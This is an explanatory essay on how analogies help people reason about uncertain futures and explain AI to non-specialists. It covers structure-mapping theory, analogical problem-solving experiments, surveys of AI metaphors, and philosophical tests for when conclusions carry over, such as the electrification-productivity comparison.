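# Using analogies to explore uncertain futures and to explain AI to non-specialists

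## What an analogy is and why people use one when they have no model

An analogy is a comparison between two things that lets someone draw a conclusion about one from what they know of the other. Scientists, judges, teachers and campaigners all reason this way. Joseph Priestley, the eighteenth-century chemist, thought that every discovery not made by accident came from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* says Priestley may have exaggerated, but that analogies have led to fruitful lines of inquiry in many fields.

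People rely on analogies most when they face something new. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a current example, and commentators have compared it to electricity, nuclear fission, the human brain and dozens of other things. Some of them want to work out what AI might bring. Others already have a view and want to explain it to non-specialists or persuade them of it.

### Water and electric current

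The stock classroom analogy compares an electric circuit with plumbing. Plumbing is the *source*, the familiar thing from which the reasoning starts, and the circuit is the *target*, the less understood thing about which someone wants a conclusion. Between them lies a *mapping*, a list of which parts and relations of the source correspond to which parts and relations of the target. Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, set out the mapping roughly like this:

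| Plumbing (source) | Circuit (target) |
|---|---|
| Pump | Battery |
| Pipe | Wire |
| Narrow section of pipe | Resistor |
| Water pressure | Voltage |
| Rate of flow | Current |
| More pressure, more flow | More voltage, more current |
| Narrower pipe, less flow | More resistance, less current |

A stronger pump pushes more water through the pipe each second, so by the mapping in the table, a stronger battery should drive more current through the wire. This is a *carried-over conclusion*, a claim about the target that rests on the mapping and that nobody has yet observed in the target. This one is true, because Ohm's law, I = V/R, gives the current (I) as the voltage (V) divided by the resistance (R). The analogy can also help beginners, who tend to merge current and voltage into one vague "strength", because it matches voltage to water pressure and current to the amount of water passing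 each second. The help is limited, because Gentner and Gentner found that many people also confuse water pressure with the amount of flow.

Water pours out of a cut pipe, but electricity doesn't spill out of a cut wire, although the same mapping implies that it should. The current stops, because a steady current needs a closed loop. A difference that stops a carried-over conclusion from holding is a *breaking point*, and every analogy has some. In *What's Wrong with the Water circuit analogy?*, Nave recommends the water analogy for simple direct-current circuits but passes on a college teacher's warning against using it for motors and generators, because it leaves out the energy in the magnetic field around a wire.

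The electrical terms "current" and "flow" come from a comparison with water in pipes, but people who use them today are probably not thinking of pipes. Such terms are *metaphors*, which describe one thing as if it were another, often without stating the comparison. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review of AI metaphors by a legal research organization, notes that an analogy, unlike a metaphor, has to explain or predict something. It then uses the two words more or less interchangeably because people seem to process both in similar ways. That is reasonable for studying their effects but less helpful for checking them, because nobody can look for the places where a comparison fails until someone has written down what corresponds to what.

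### Structure-mapping

Water and electricity look nothing alike, so the comparison between them must rest on something other than resemblance. Most researchers now start from the account that the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in *Structure-Mapping* (1983), which begins by separating attributes from relations. An attribute describes one object, as in "the sun is yellow," or YELLOW(sun) in logical notation. A relation connects two or more objects, as in "the planet revolves around the sun," or REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun). Higher-order relations connect other relations, as when the sun's pull on the planet *causes* the planet to revolve.

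On this account, a person who hears an analogy pairs up the objects, drops their attributes and tries to keep the relations between them. People keep some relations and not others, favoring those that form a connected system, a preference Gentner named systematicity.

Gentner's main example is Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom with the solar system, in which the nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electrons to planets. People don't infer from it that the nucleus is yellow. The sun is also more massive and hotter than a planet, and these two facts have the same logical form, but only the first carries over to the atom. This is because mass belongs to a system with distance, attraction and orbit, in which a change to one affects the others. Gravity follows F = Gmm′/R², where m and m′ are the two masses, R is the distance between them and G is a constant. The attraction between nucleus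 and electron follows an equation of the same form, with electric charges in place of masses. Temperature appears in neither equation, so the difference in temperature doesn't carry over.

Surface resemblance adds little to an analogy. The analogy between a battery and a reservoir is equally good whether or not both are cylindrical. Gentner calls a comparison based only on looks, such as a sunflower with the sun, a "mere appearance" match. A source that resembles the target in every respect can also be a poor guide to causes, because it is hard to tell which of the shared features matters. Ordinary readers seem to interpret and judge comparisons as the theory predicts. When Gentner asked people to interpret comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb", they wrote mostly about relations, and they rated as most apt the comparisons for which they had written the most about relations.

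The theory explains which conclusions people will try to carry over, but Gentner left the question of whether they are true to a separate check. Rutherford's analogy shows why that check is needed. It is about as systematic as an analogy can be, yet physicists still had to give up the idea of electrons circling like planets. Keith Holyoak, another psychologist, gave the reasoner's purpose a larger role and defined analogy as similarity with respect to a goal. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reports that researchers have since come to agree on most of the core points, though they still argue over whether causal analogies need a mental process of their own. Gentner proposed structure-mapping and so is not a neutral judge of its success, but the article does list the disputes.

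People might still reach their answers some other way and use the language of water only to report them. Gentner and Gentner tested that possibility by comparing the water analogy with one in which current is a crowd pushing through gates. The crowd analogy makes resistors easier to understand. Two gates side by side let through twice as many people as one, and two resistors side by side do pass more current than one. People who think of water tend to see two obstacles and predict less current. The water analogy should make batteries easier, because stacking one tank on another doubles the height and therefore the pressure, while placing them side by side leaves the pressure unchanged, and batteries behave the same way.

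Of the 36 students in the first experiment, 15 used the same analogy throughout, and they made mistakes where the experimenters had predicted. Students who thought of electricity as flowing water did better on questions about batteries, while those who thought of it as a moving crowd did better on questions about resistors. Fifteen people is a very small sample, and the statistical result was borderline.

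The second experiment taught 18 students either the crowd picture or one of two versions of the water picture. On side-by-side resistors, 93% of the crowd group's answers put the current at or above that of a single resistor, against 63% in the water groups. But the water picture did not give the expected advantage on questions about batteries, probably because the students did not understand how water tanks behave. When the experimenters quizzed them about the sources of the analogies, they answered well under half of the questions about rates of flow correctly. A similar misunderstanding probably explains the mistake about resistors, since two narrow pipes side by side pass more water than one.

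I take two things from this pair of studies.

 The choice of source changes the answers people reach, and an analogy can be no better than its user's knowledge of the source.

### Working without a model

Anyone who knows Ohm's law no longer needs to compare electricity to water in pipes. The law is a small *system model*, an account of a system's parts and how they interact that is good enough to work out what a change would do. For example, doubling the voltage across the same resistor doubles the current. A teacher can also use the law to check each conclusion drawn from the plumbing analogy.

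Many of the problems people most want to reason about offer nothing like this. The American research organization RAND helped develop the study of *deep uncertainty*, which RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the forces driving a system relate, how probable the values of its key variables are, or how to value the possible outcomes. A roulette player is uncertain too, but knows how the wheel works, the odds and the payout. Someone deciding today how to govern the AI of several decades from now may have no equivalent of any of these.

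A model can still mislead people if it leaves out something important. Most of the planners' passenger forecasts for the Channel Tunnel between England and France ignored competition from low-cost airlines and how ferry companies would change their prices. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still carried fewer passengers than predicted. Better probabilities for the variables already included would not have fixed the forecasts.

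Schmitt Olabisi, who builds models of environmental systems, writes in the blog post *Dealing with deep uncertainty* that "we can't model something that nobody knows about". The post equates deep uncertainty with "unknown unknowns". One reader objected that, under RAND's definition of deep uncertainty, analysts may still be able to list the possibilities. Schmitt Olabisi agreed that the two ideas differ but maintained that they are related.

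RAND's best-known method, Robust Decision Making, typically runs a simulation thousands of times under different assumptions and looks for policies that work well across the results. This requires an existing simulation, which people facing an open-ended challenge don't yet have. To build a model of what AI will do to society, they have to choose its parts, and for that they need some idea of which questions matter and whose expertise is relevant. At the outset, nobody knows whether the problem is one for labor economists, arms-control negotiators or the people who regulate power companies.

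An analogy supplies a provisional answer because the parts of its source have names and the problems are on record. Comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution soon raises the question of who will get the gains, since British wages stagnated or fell for roughly the first fifty years while the owners of capital prospered. Comparing it with nuclear fission draws attention to scarce inputs and who controls them. LawAI finds that the terms people choose for a technology affect which disciplines study it and what tools they use, and that comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms strongly influenced the early debates over nanotechnology. People who rely on an analogy may therefore all miss a question that has no counterpart in the source.

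### Exploring and explaining

An analogy is exploratory when people use it to find questions, and communicative when they think they understand something and want others to understand it too. Advocates like analogies because they make a complex idea digestible and intuitively appealing. The same analogy can serve both purposes, but is judged by a different test for each.

An exploratory analogy succeeds if it raises a question worth checking, even if the answer turns out to be no. Before about 1900, most factories that used power generated their own; later they bought it from central stations. This history raises the question of whether firms will come to buy intellectual work from AI providers in the same way, which spending figures can help to answer. It also raises the question of whether governments should regulate AI providers as a natural monopoly, as they regulate the electricity grid.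 The comparison is weaker here, because electricity needed a new network of wires to every home and AI travels over data networks that already exist. The question is still useful because it leads people to consider where else a monopoly in AI might arise.

A communicative analogy succeeds if the listener ends up with a true belief. Science-Education-Research's *Current only slows down at the resistor* describes Amy, a Year 10 pupil (aged 14 or 15) whose teachers had compared electric current to water flowing through a pipe. Amy imagined water slowing down where the pipe narrows, and thought resistance did the same to a current. In fact water speeds up in a narrow section, and the current is the same all the way round a simple loop. Amy had accepted the analogy and reasoned from it sensibly, but it failed as an explanation because it left her with a false belief about current.

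An analogy can also explain an idea without persuading the listener. For example, an "intelligence explosion" is often compared to a nuclear chain reaction. A splitting atom releases two or three neutrons, which can split further atoms, and so on. Similarly, an AI system that improves itself might become better at making the next improvement. A listener can understand this comparison, be able to say what would have to be true of AI for the process to run away, and still think an intelligence explosion unlikely.

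An analogy offered as an explanation causes problems when people treat it as evidence. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) grants that analogies help to explain concepts, but complains that people constantly mistake them for arguments, and often intend them as arguments, so listeners wrongly believe that a specific, credible model of AI lies behind them. A vivid analogy can mislead someone this way if they have no model of the system to compare it with, but that doesn't rule out drawing any conclusions from analogies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the power of analogies to justify a claim as not entirely separable from their power to suggest one. If the causes that produced an outcome in the source case are also at work in the target case, that is some reason to expect the same outcome. How strong a reason depends on the particular conclusion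 and on what else differs between the two cases.

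## Finding past cases and comparisons worth considering

People rarely search for an analogy. They start reasoning from one that comes to mind, often because it looks like the problem they face. Since about 1980, psychologists have been testing how often people think of the useful case. In many of their experiments, people failed to think of a helpful story they had read earlier in the same session.

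### The general and the tumor

In the best-known experiments, Gick and Holyoak (1980, *Analogical Problem Solving*) gave students a medical puzzle. A patient has a stomach tumor that surgeons can't remove. Strong rays would destroy the tumor but also the healthy tissue they pass through, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor.

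Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined so that a large force would set off the explosives and a small group could pass. The general divides the army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive at once.

Of 50 students who got only the medical puzzle, 8% thought of converging rays. Another 47 read the story first, with a note that it might contain hints, and 76% of them found the solution or part of it. In a later experiment, students memorized the story along with two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a memory test, and then got the puzzle. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it. Of the 15 who were told nothing, only 3 found the solution or part of it. Two of those 3 gave partial answers and said they had not considered using the stories. Both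 groups remembered the story equally well, so forgetting can't explain the difference.

These groups were small, and the share who noticed the analogy unprompted varied. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, put the typical results at about 10% with no story, 30% after the story and 75% after a hint. Starting on the puzzle before reading the story doesn't seem to help. When Gick and Holyoak interrupted students who were working on the puzzle and had them read and recall the story, 35% solved it without a hint, compared with 41% of those who read the story first.

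An analogy can also keep people from thinking of other ideas. Of the students who had read no story, 28% suggested shielding the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2% of those who had read about the general. That did little harm here because the general's solution was a good one. In another experiment, students had to solve the general's problem themselves. Of the 24 who proposed sending small groups down a single road one after another, ten went on to propose spreading the rays out over time, which would affect the healthy tissue as much as the tumor. They may not have believed in the idea, since they were asked to give every proposal, including ones they later rejected.

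### Why the wrong case comes to mind

Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, had 30 students read 32 short stories. About a week later, the students read 18 new ones and wrote down any of the earlier stories that each one reminded them of. In one of the earlier stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses, the hawk offers him some of her feathers, and he gratefully promises never to shoot at hawks again. Some students later read a story with the same plot but different characters, in which a country offers to sell computers to a neighbor that has attacked it. Others read about an eagle who gives feathers to a sportsman and gets shot anyway.

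People can recognize a good analogy when they see both cases, but they are much worse at recalling a matching case from memory. In one experiment, new stories that shared only characters and events with an old one reminded students of it 78% of the time, while new stories that shared its plot did so 44% of the time. The same students then rated how well conclusions from one story would hold for the other, and gave shared plots 4.4 out of 5 and shared characters and events 2.8. The rating instructions warned against superficial resemblance, which may have widened the gap, but the overall pattern held in a later experiment without the warning.

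Holyoak and Koh measured the two kinds of likeness separately, using a story about repairing a sealed lightbulb with several weak beams. In some versions the beams were lasers, which resemble the rays in the medical puzzle, and in others they were ultrasound. Switching from lasers to ultrasound doesn't change the solution, but it cut the share of students who solved the puzzle unaided from 51% to 26%. After a hint, the shares were nearly equal (68% and 64%). They also varied the reason for using weak beams. In some versions a strong beam would break the glass, just as strong rays would destroy tissue, and in others no machine could produce a strong beam. This difference affected how many students solved the puzzle both before and after the hint.

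A group at the University of Geneva disputes the general conclusion that surface similarity influences recall more than structure does. Raynal, Clément and Sander (2020), in *Are Superficially Dissimilar Analogs better retrieved than Superficially Similar Disanalogs?*, report three story-recall experiments in which shared structure had the stronger influence. Raynal, Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the "retrieval gap"*, asked people which of their own memories a short anecdote brought to mind. When the anecdote put a familiar plot in an unusual setting, such as making up an excuse not to go to an art exhibition, people recalled more events that shared only the plot than events that shared only the setting.

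AlphaGalileo's *Content or form?*, a press release about the group's review of around a hundred studies, reconciles the findings by proposing that people recall cases with a similar structure when a familiar category such as "excuse" or "superstition" fits the situation, and cases that look similar when none does. The release calls this the end of the debate, which seems premature. Raynal and colleagues themselves describe experiments by another team in which people recalled lookalike cases more often even with a category as familiar as robbery. Even if the Geneva group is right, people trying to understand a new technology often have no familiar category to put it in, so they would still tend to recall lookalikes.

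### What specialists think of first

Expertise helps people find good comparisons, up to a point. Holyoak and Koh cite research in which physics novices represented problems by their surface features and experts by deeper structure, and they expect experts to be better at finding useful analogies in other fields. Those experts knew their subject well, but nobody has comparable experience of what advanced AI does to a society, so specialists tend to suggest cases from their own training.

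AI experts seem to anchor their thinking in very different comparisons, though the evidence for this is informal. Geoffrey Hinton and other pioneers of neural networks took inspiration from the brain. An economist is more likely to start from steam power or electrification, and an arms-control specialist from nuclear weapons. Two experts can argue about AI policy without noticing that they have different comparisons in mind.

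A specialist's own field is still a reasonable place to start looking for comparisons, though looking only there causes problems. Students who misunderstood water got little help from the water analogy, and an economist who knows the history of British wages will make fewer mistakes using it as a comparison than a physicist would.

### Fifty-five comparisons for AI

One easy remedy is to read a list of comparisons that other people have used. LawAI's survey collected 55 for AI and sorted them into five groups: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, and what unintended effects it has. The survey also notes what each comparison emphasizes to policymakers. These are mostly issues rather than finished policies, but the direction of policy they suggest is usually clear.

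| Group | AI as... | Policy it favors |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | An ordinary IT product | Existing product-safety and procurement rules |
| | A field of science | Shared data, better reporting of results, openness over secrecy |
| How it works | A base that other systems build on | Liability for developers whose errors spread to later systems |
| | An autonomous system | Human control and clear responsibility for what the system does |
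| How people relate to it | A tool | Engineering standards for reliability |
| | An animal | Protection from abuse, and rules on who answers for harm |
| What people use it for | A substitute for labor | Retraining and compensation for workers |
| | A strategic asset, like nuclear weapons | Managing rivalry between states and limiting the technology's spread |
| What it causes | A pollutant | Limits on the energy that AI training uses |
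| | A source of unforeseen disasters | Preparation for rare, severe events that markets won't address |

Someone who has only thought of AI as a tool can find several new questions in the table. For instance, LawAI notes that people who treat AI as a product may miss risks that arise during development, before there is anything to sell.

The survey has limits as a source of analogies. Many of its entries are literal descriptions of AI, such as that it is a field of science or that training it uses a lot of energy. LawAI also declines to rank the comparisons because different ones may suit different purposes. Only a few entries, such as electricity and nuclear weapons, refer to past cases whose outcomes readers can look up, so anyone who wants to know what happened in earlier cases has to find those cases themselves.

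### A way to search

The experiments suggest that memory alone is a poor way to find them. A more deliberate search has five steps:

1. **State the question.** A case can be a good match for one question about AI and useless for another.
2. **Describe the target in abstract relations.** Leave out the technology's own vocabulary and write who does what to whom, and what depends on what. For the medical puzzle this might be "a force strong enough to do the job would cause damage on the way in."
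3. **Look for cases with those relations in several fields.** Ask people from other professions, since different cases will occur to them.
4. **Include failures and non-events.** Look for attempts that didn't work and for predicted upheavals that never came.
5. **Record why each case stayed or went.** Somebody else can then challenge the choice.

The second step has the best experimental support. As Holyoak and Koh recount, some students in Gick and Holyoak's *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983) read two stories with converging solutions, such as the general's attack and a fire put out from several sides, and wrote down how the stories were alike. These students solved the medical puzzle more often than students who had read only one such story, both before and after a hint. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) extended this work, starting from the idea that a general rule drawn from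 several examples can work better than any one of them. *Reviving inert knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) likewise concludes that abstraction helps people recall past events that share relations with a new one. So a searcher who has found two promising cases should write down what the cases have in common and search again with that description.

Holyoak and Koh point out that people understand an unfamiliar problem poorly at first, so they can't reliably tell which of its features matter. A relational description of advanced AI is therefore partly a guess, so it is safer to write two descriptions that disagree and search with both.

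Finding failures and non-events takes deliberate effort because people tell fewer stories about them. People still cite thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children and led to much stricter drug testing, but a drug that regulators quietly turned down is harder to remember. A collection made up only of disasters makes disaster look normal and is useless for estimating a base rate.

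### Machines and wages

Suppose the question is "What happens to wages when machines take over a large share of tasks?" A relational description might go like this: owners of a new, cheap input use it for work they used to pay people to do. How much those people can earn afterward depends on which tasks are left, how many others can do them, and whether the workers own any of the new input.

That description assumes that the machines replace workers. A rival one would say that the new input lets each worker produce more. LawAI's survey has both, listing AI as a "labor substitute" and as a "labor enhancer", with "intelligence forklift" as an example of the second. A short search using both descriptions could produce a record like this one:

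| Case | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early industrial Britain | Keep | Machines took over skilled work, and the workers didn't own the machines |
| Cash machines in American banks | Keep | A non-event: machines took over much of a bank teller's routine work, yet the number of tellers rose for decades |
| Horses after the spread of engines | Keep as an extreme | Engines took over nearly all of their work, and the number of working horses collapsed |
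| Electrification of factories | Drop | Electricity mostly replaced other artificial power, so it took over few human tasks |
| American railroad strikes of 1877 | Drop | Companies cut wages in a downturn, without machines taking over the work |

Early industrial Britain is the closest match. Real wages stagnated or fell for roughly fifty years, a period historians call Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels. Factory owners had reorganized production around machines so that less skilled people could do the work, which weakened skilled workers' bargaining position. Wages eventually rose, but fifty years is longer than most working lives. The case is therefore useful for considering both the final outcome and how long the gains might take to reach office workers if AI makes their work easier to learn.

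Comparing bank tellers with horses can keep us from settling too soon on one answer about how automation affects workers. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers spent more of their time on other services. Horses, which were replaced by engines, show what can happen when almost no tasks are left. They are a strange comparison for wages because they can't retrain, vote or own shares. But those differences are a good start on a list of what protects human workers.

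Electrification is the surprising omission, since "the new electricity" is among the most familiar descriptions of AI, and LawAI connects it with inequality and the changing value of capital and labor. But for most factories, switching to electricity meant exchanging one source of mechanical power for another, and the switch never provoked much fear of mass unemployment. Because the entry gives this reason, an economist who thinks electric motors later made human work easier to automate can dispute it.

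### Who can stop a dangerous project?

A different question about the same technology may need a different description. In one such description, someone is building something that others fear, and another party controls something the builder needs, such as a material, money or a permit. To obstruct the project, that party must know about it and be willing to refuse, and the builder must have no easy way to get the same thing elsewhere.

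The tellers and the horses are no longer useful comparisons. Early industrial Britain still is, but now as a case about who lacks a veto rather than who gets the gains. The Luddites, skilled textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, tried to stop the project themselves. The government sided with the owners and had many of them executed.

Other fields offer more cases to consider. Nuclear fission is one, because it needs scarce materials and because scientists led by Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to stop publishing sensitive results. Another is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned an entire class of weapon, is worth including as a failure because the Soviet Union signed it and secretly kept a large weapons program going.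 Campaigns against particular weapons have had mixed results. LawAI cites the argument that vivid accounts of injuries helped campaigners win bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, but that the same approach has worked less well against "killer robots."

Few people would think of Soviet cybernetics unprompted. In the early 1950s, anti-American campaigns in the Soviet Union attacked the field, which studied control and communication in machines and living things, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". The objection was ideological and had little to do with danger, but the case still works as a comparison because the state controlled the institutions that researchers depended on. By LawAI's account, the rejection of any likeness between minds and machines held the field back for decades, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences didn't recognize the label "AI" until 1987. By then the United States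 was four years into a $1 billion program to build machines that think. A government that can stop a project at home may be unable to stop it abroad, so the next step is to look for cases in which several rivals stopped together.

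## Testing which conclusions carry over

Each analogous case suggests several conclusions about the new one, and some of them will be false. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun and get their light from it, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that living things inhabit them too. The similarities were real, but nobody has found life on any of those planets.

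In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse laid out arguments like Reid's in a way that makes them easier to check. She put the source and target in two columns and sorted their features into three groups: known likenesses, known differences, and features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. The conclusion being carried over comes from the last group. If Earth is the source and Mars the target, the known likenesses are that both orbit the Sun and have at least one moon, a known difference is that Mars has thinner air, and the unknown is whether Mars has life.

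The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Hesse's table can be read in two directions. Reading across, which is all Reid did, shows whether Mars shares a feature of the Earth. Reading down the Earth column shows whether one feature of the Earth is related to another, such as whether having a moon helps a planet support life.

### Why counting likenesses isn't enough

John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher, came close to judging analogies by adding up the likenesses and subtracting the differences. He reasoned that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, the chance that they agree in some further property is about 0.9. He applied this rule only where people already know a lot about both things, and so dismissed Reid's argument about the planets.

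The arithmetic depends on what counts as one property. "Has moons" could count as one likeness between Earth and Mars, or as a likeness (both have at least one) and a difference (Mars has two). The list is also a biased sample, because someone who favors the comparison will think of likenesses and a critic will think of differences.

Even someone who counted similarities honestly would include some that have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave an example. "Has the same color as" follows the same logical rules among swans as "has the same length as" does among line segments. In both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but nobody would infer from these shared rules that lines of the same length do too.

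An extra similarity can weaken a conclusion. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is freezing, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life harder, and early Mars was probably a better place for it. The example is also evidence against using Gentner's systematicity as a measure of truth, because the match with present-day Mars is more systematic than the match with early Mars.

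### A link in the source that nothing is known to break

Hesse required the known similarities to be causally linked to the conclusion in the source, and rejected any analogy whose target is known to lack an essential part of that link. For example, physicists once developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a fluid. Fluid that leaves one place must turn up in another, but physicists later discovered that heat can appear and disappear, as when friction warms a pair of hands. For Hesse, that discovery made the analogy unacceptable. Hesse also required the source and target to resemble each other in observable ways, which would exclude most analogies in mathematics.

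Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, kept the core of this test and loosened the rest. An analogy has to meet two requirements:

1. **A stated link in the source.** The person making the argument must say how the known likenesses connect to the conclusion. The link may be a cause, a proof, a legal reason or a strong correlation.
2. **No known difference that breaks it.** There must be some reason to think the same link could hold in the target, and nothing it depends on may be known to be missing there.

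The procedure is easiest to see in mathematics. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. Suppose we want to know whether the cube likewise has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. The way to find out is to examine why the square has the largest area, since a list of ways in which boxes resemble rectangles won't settle the question. A rectangle with sides a and b has area ab, and fixing the perimeter fixes a + b. The product of two positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal.

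Three positive numbers with a fixed sum also have the largest product when they are equal. A box with edges a, b and c has faces of area ab, bc and ca, and their sum is fixed because the surface area is fixed. Their product is a²b²c², the square of the volume. The volume is therefore largest when the three faces have equal areas, which makes the box a cube. Boxes differ from rectangles in many ways, but none of the differences affects this argument.

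Judges use a similar test. In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held a ginger beer manufacturer liable to a customer who had fallen ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. It did so because the company could have foreseen the harm and the customer had no chance to inspect the drink. A later court applied the same principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse, despite the obvious differences between a lift and a bottle of ginger beer. Another court refused to apply it to a crane that had injured a workman, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects, so part of the reason for the original ruling was missing.

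Bartha also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, so its criticism of rival theories isn't neutral. But Bartha concedes there that his own requirements may be too vague or too permissive. He also describes the philosopher John Norton's view that no general rule for analogies exists and each one must be judged by local facts. People can at least use the two requirements to decide which local facts to look for.

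### Known, unclear and presumed

Officials seldom have a proof or a settled theory of the source. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught a Harvard course on the uses of history in government, offered them a simpler method in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before making any comparison, officials sort what they believe about the present situation into three columns: known, unclear and presumed. They then list how each past case they have in mind is like the present and how it differs, and draw a lesson only after that.

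The order matters because a vivid past case can fill gaps in what people know about the present one. One of the clearest examples in Neustadt and May's study of American decisions is the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey had died of a flu virus that resembled the one thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic. Officials knew that the virus had spread among recruits at the base, but it was unclear whether it would spread further or how severe it would be. The memory of 1918 made a severe pandemic look more certain than it was. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but no pandemic followed.

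Russell Alexander, one of the government's scientific advisers, asked what new information would persuade the panel to stockpile the vaccine instead of using it at once. Neustadt and May call this "Alexander's question" and recommend asking, for every presumption, what you would have to learn to change your mind.

Their lists don't show which differences matter, and a long list can make a comparison look more careful than it is. Bartha's requirements help because, once someone has written down why an outcome followed in the past case, they can focus the argument on the differences that affect that explanation.

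### Yudkowsky's objection

Some critics think most reasoning by analogy should stop well before this stage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, argues this in two blog posts. *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008) argues that people turn to a resemblance when they don't know how something works but want to argue that it will work in a particular way. Two things that share one property need not share another. A computer chip's designers can show from the way transistors behave that it will add numbers, without comparing it to an abacus.

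*Failure by Analogy* (2008) proposes testing a prediction by asking how shocked you would be entitled to feel if it failed. Astronomers would have every right to be shocked if Mercury turned up in the orbit of Mars next July, but someone who argued that house prices would rise next year because they hadn't fallen in twenty years would have no right to be shocked at being wrong. The post adds that a single internal difference can make two things behave differently, however many similarities they share. Two identical programs produce the same output from the same data, but if one bit of the input changes, the outputs may have nothing in common.

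Yudkowsky's main example was the artificial neural network, a program made of many simple connected units loosely modeled on brain cells. Yudkowsky said its enthusiasts expected it to become intelligent because it was "just like the human brain". In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, he replied that one might as well build a computer shaped like a little person and hope it would get up and walk. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and a later commenter on the post wrote that the passage "has aged poorly".

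The post's objection to the brain analogy held up better than its forecast that neural networks would fail. Many neural networks achieved very little for decades, so resembling a brain was clearly not enough. The successful ones also needed huge amounts of data and computing power, and a training method that the brain isn't known to use. But the post moved too easily from its objection to its forecast, because the lack of any guarantee that neural networks would work was no reason to expect them to fail.

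Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky at the time, questioned the distinction between surface and depth. His *Abstraction, Not Analogy* gives the example of a hammer, whose color and texture don't affect how hard it is to carry but matter to someone who wants to hang it on a wall. This fits Bartha's second requirement, that a difference is serious only in relation to a particular conclusion. Anyone using an analogy still needs to explain why the chosen features are relevant.

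### What an unexplained likeness justifies

If people had to know that two things share a cause before drawing an analogy between them, they couldn't use analogies in most cases where they need them most. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its color, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. Pointed metal rods attracted the fluid. Franklin knew of no cause that connected the twelve properties with attraction to points, but he guessed that points would attract lightning too and proposed an experiment to find out.

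In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann was testing new compounds against muscle spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that it might also relieve pain like morphine, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and people showed that it did. The curled tails were a good reason to test the drug for pain relief, but it would have been reckless to prescribe it on that evidence alone.

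The Stanford Encyclopedia says such a guess has "prima facie plausibility", meaning that it has passed a first screening and deserves investigation, unlike the many ideas that are merely possible. This status is different from a probability, such as 10% or 60%, and the article warns that it is hard to translate one into the other.

Another reason for caution is that someone who draws an analogy often learns no new facts. In the usual mathematical account, evidence E supports a hypothesis H if learning E makes H more probable given background knowledge K, so that Pr(H | E, K) is greater than Pr(H | K). Franklin already knew about both lightning and the laboratory sparks, and the analogy between them made a hypothesis seem worth testing.

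How thoroughly to investigate an analogy depends on how much effort that takes and how much harm a mistake would do. A likeness between AI and an earlier technology can be enough to justify collecting data or running a small trial, even if no one has explained why the two should turn out alike. It might also justify an inexpensive precaution that a government can easily reverse. A permanent law needs an explicit reason why the conclusion carries over to AI, and a check for differences that would undermine that reason.

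### The factory and the dynamo

The widely used argument that "electrification took decades to raise factory productivity, so AI will too" does include a stated link. Rinehart (2026) described the electrification of factories in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, and the "AI as Normal Technology" position includes a similar expectation of slow adoption.

The economic historian Paul David made the story famous by comparing it with computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, answered that the same had once been true of electricity. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not supply half until around 1920.

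Productivity followed a similar course. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, use a measure called total factor productivity, which compares output with all the labor and capital that go into it. In American manufacturing it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. They explain the delay roughly like this:

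1. Factories ran on steam or water power, which turned long overhead shafts connected to the machines by belts. The equipment still worked, so it didn't pay to replace it.
2. Owners who bought electric motors often used them to turn sections of the old shafts. This "group drive" added equipment without changing how the factory worked.
3. Bought-in electricity became much cheaper after about 1914–17, as large regional power stations took over from factories' own generators.
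4. In the 1920s, firms built new factories with a motor on each machine, known as "unit drive". Without the heavy shafts overhead, the buildings could be light and have a single story, and the machines could stand in the order of the work.
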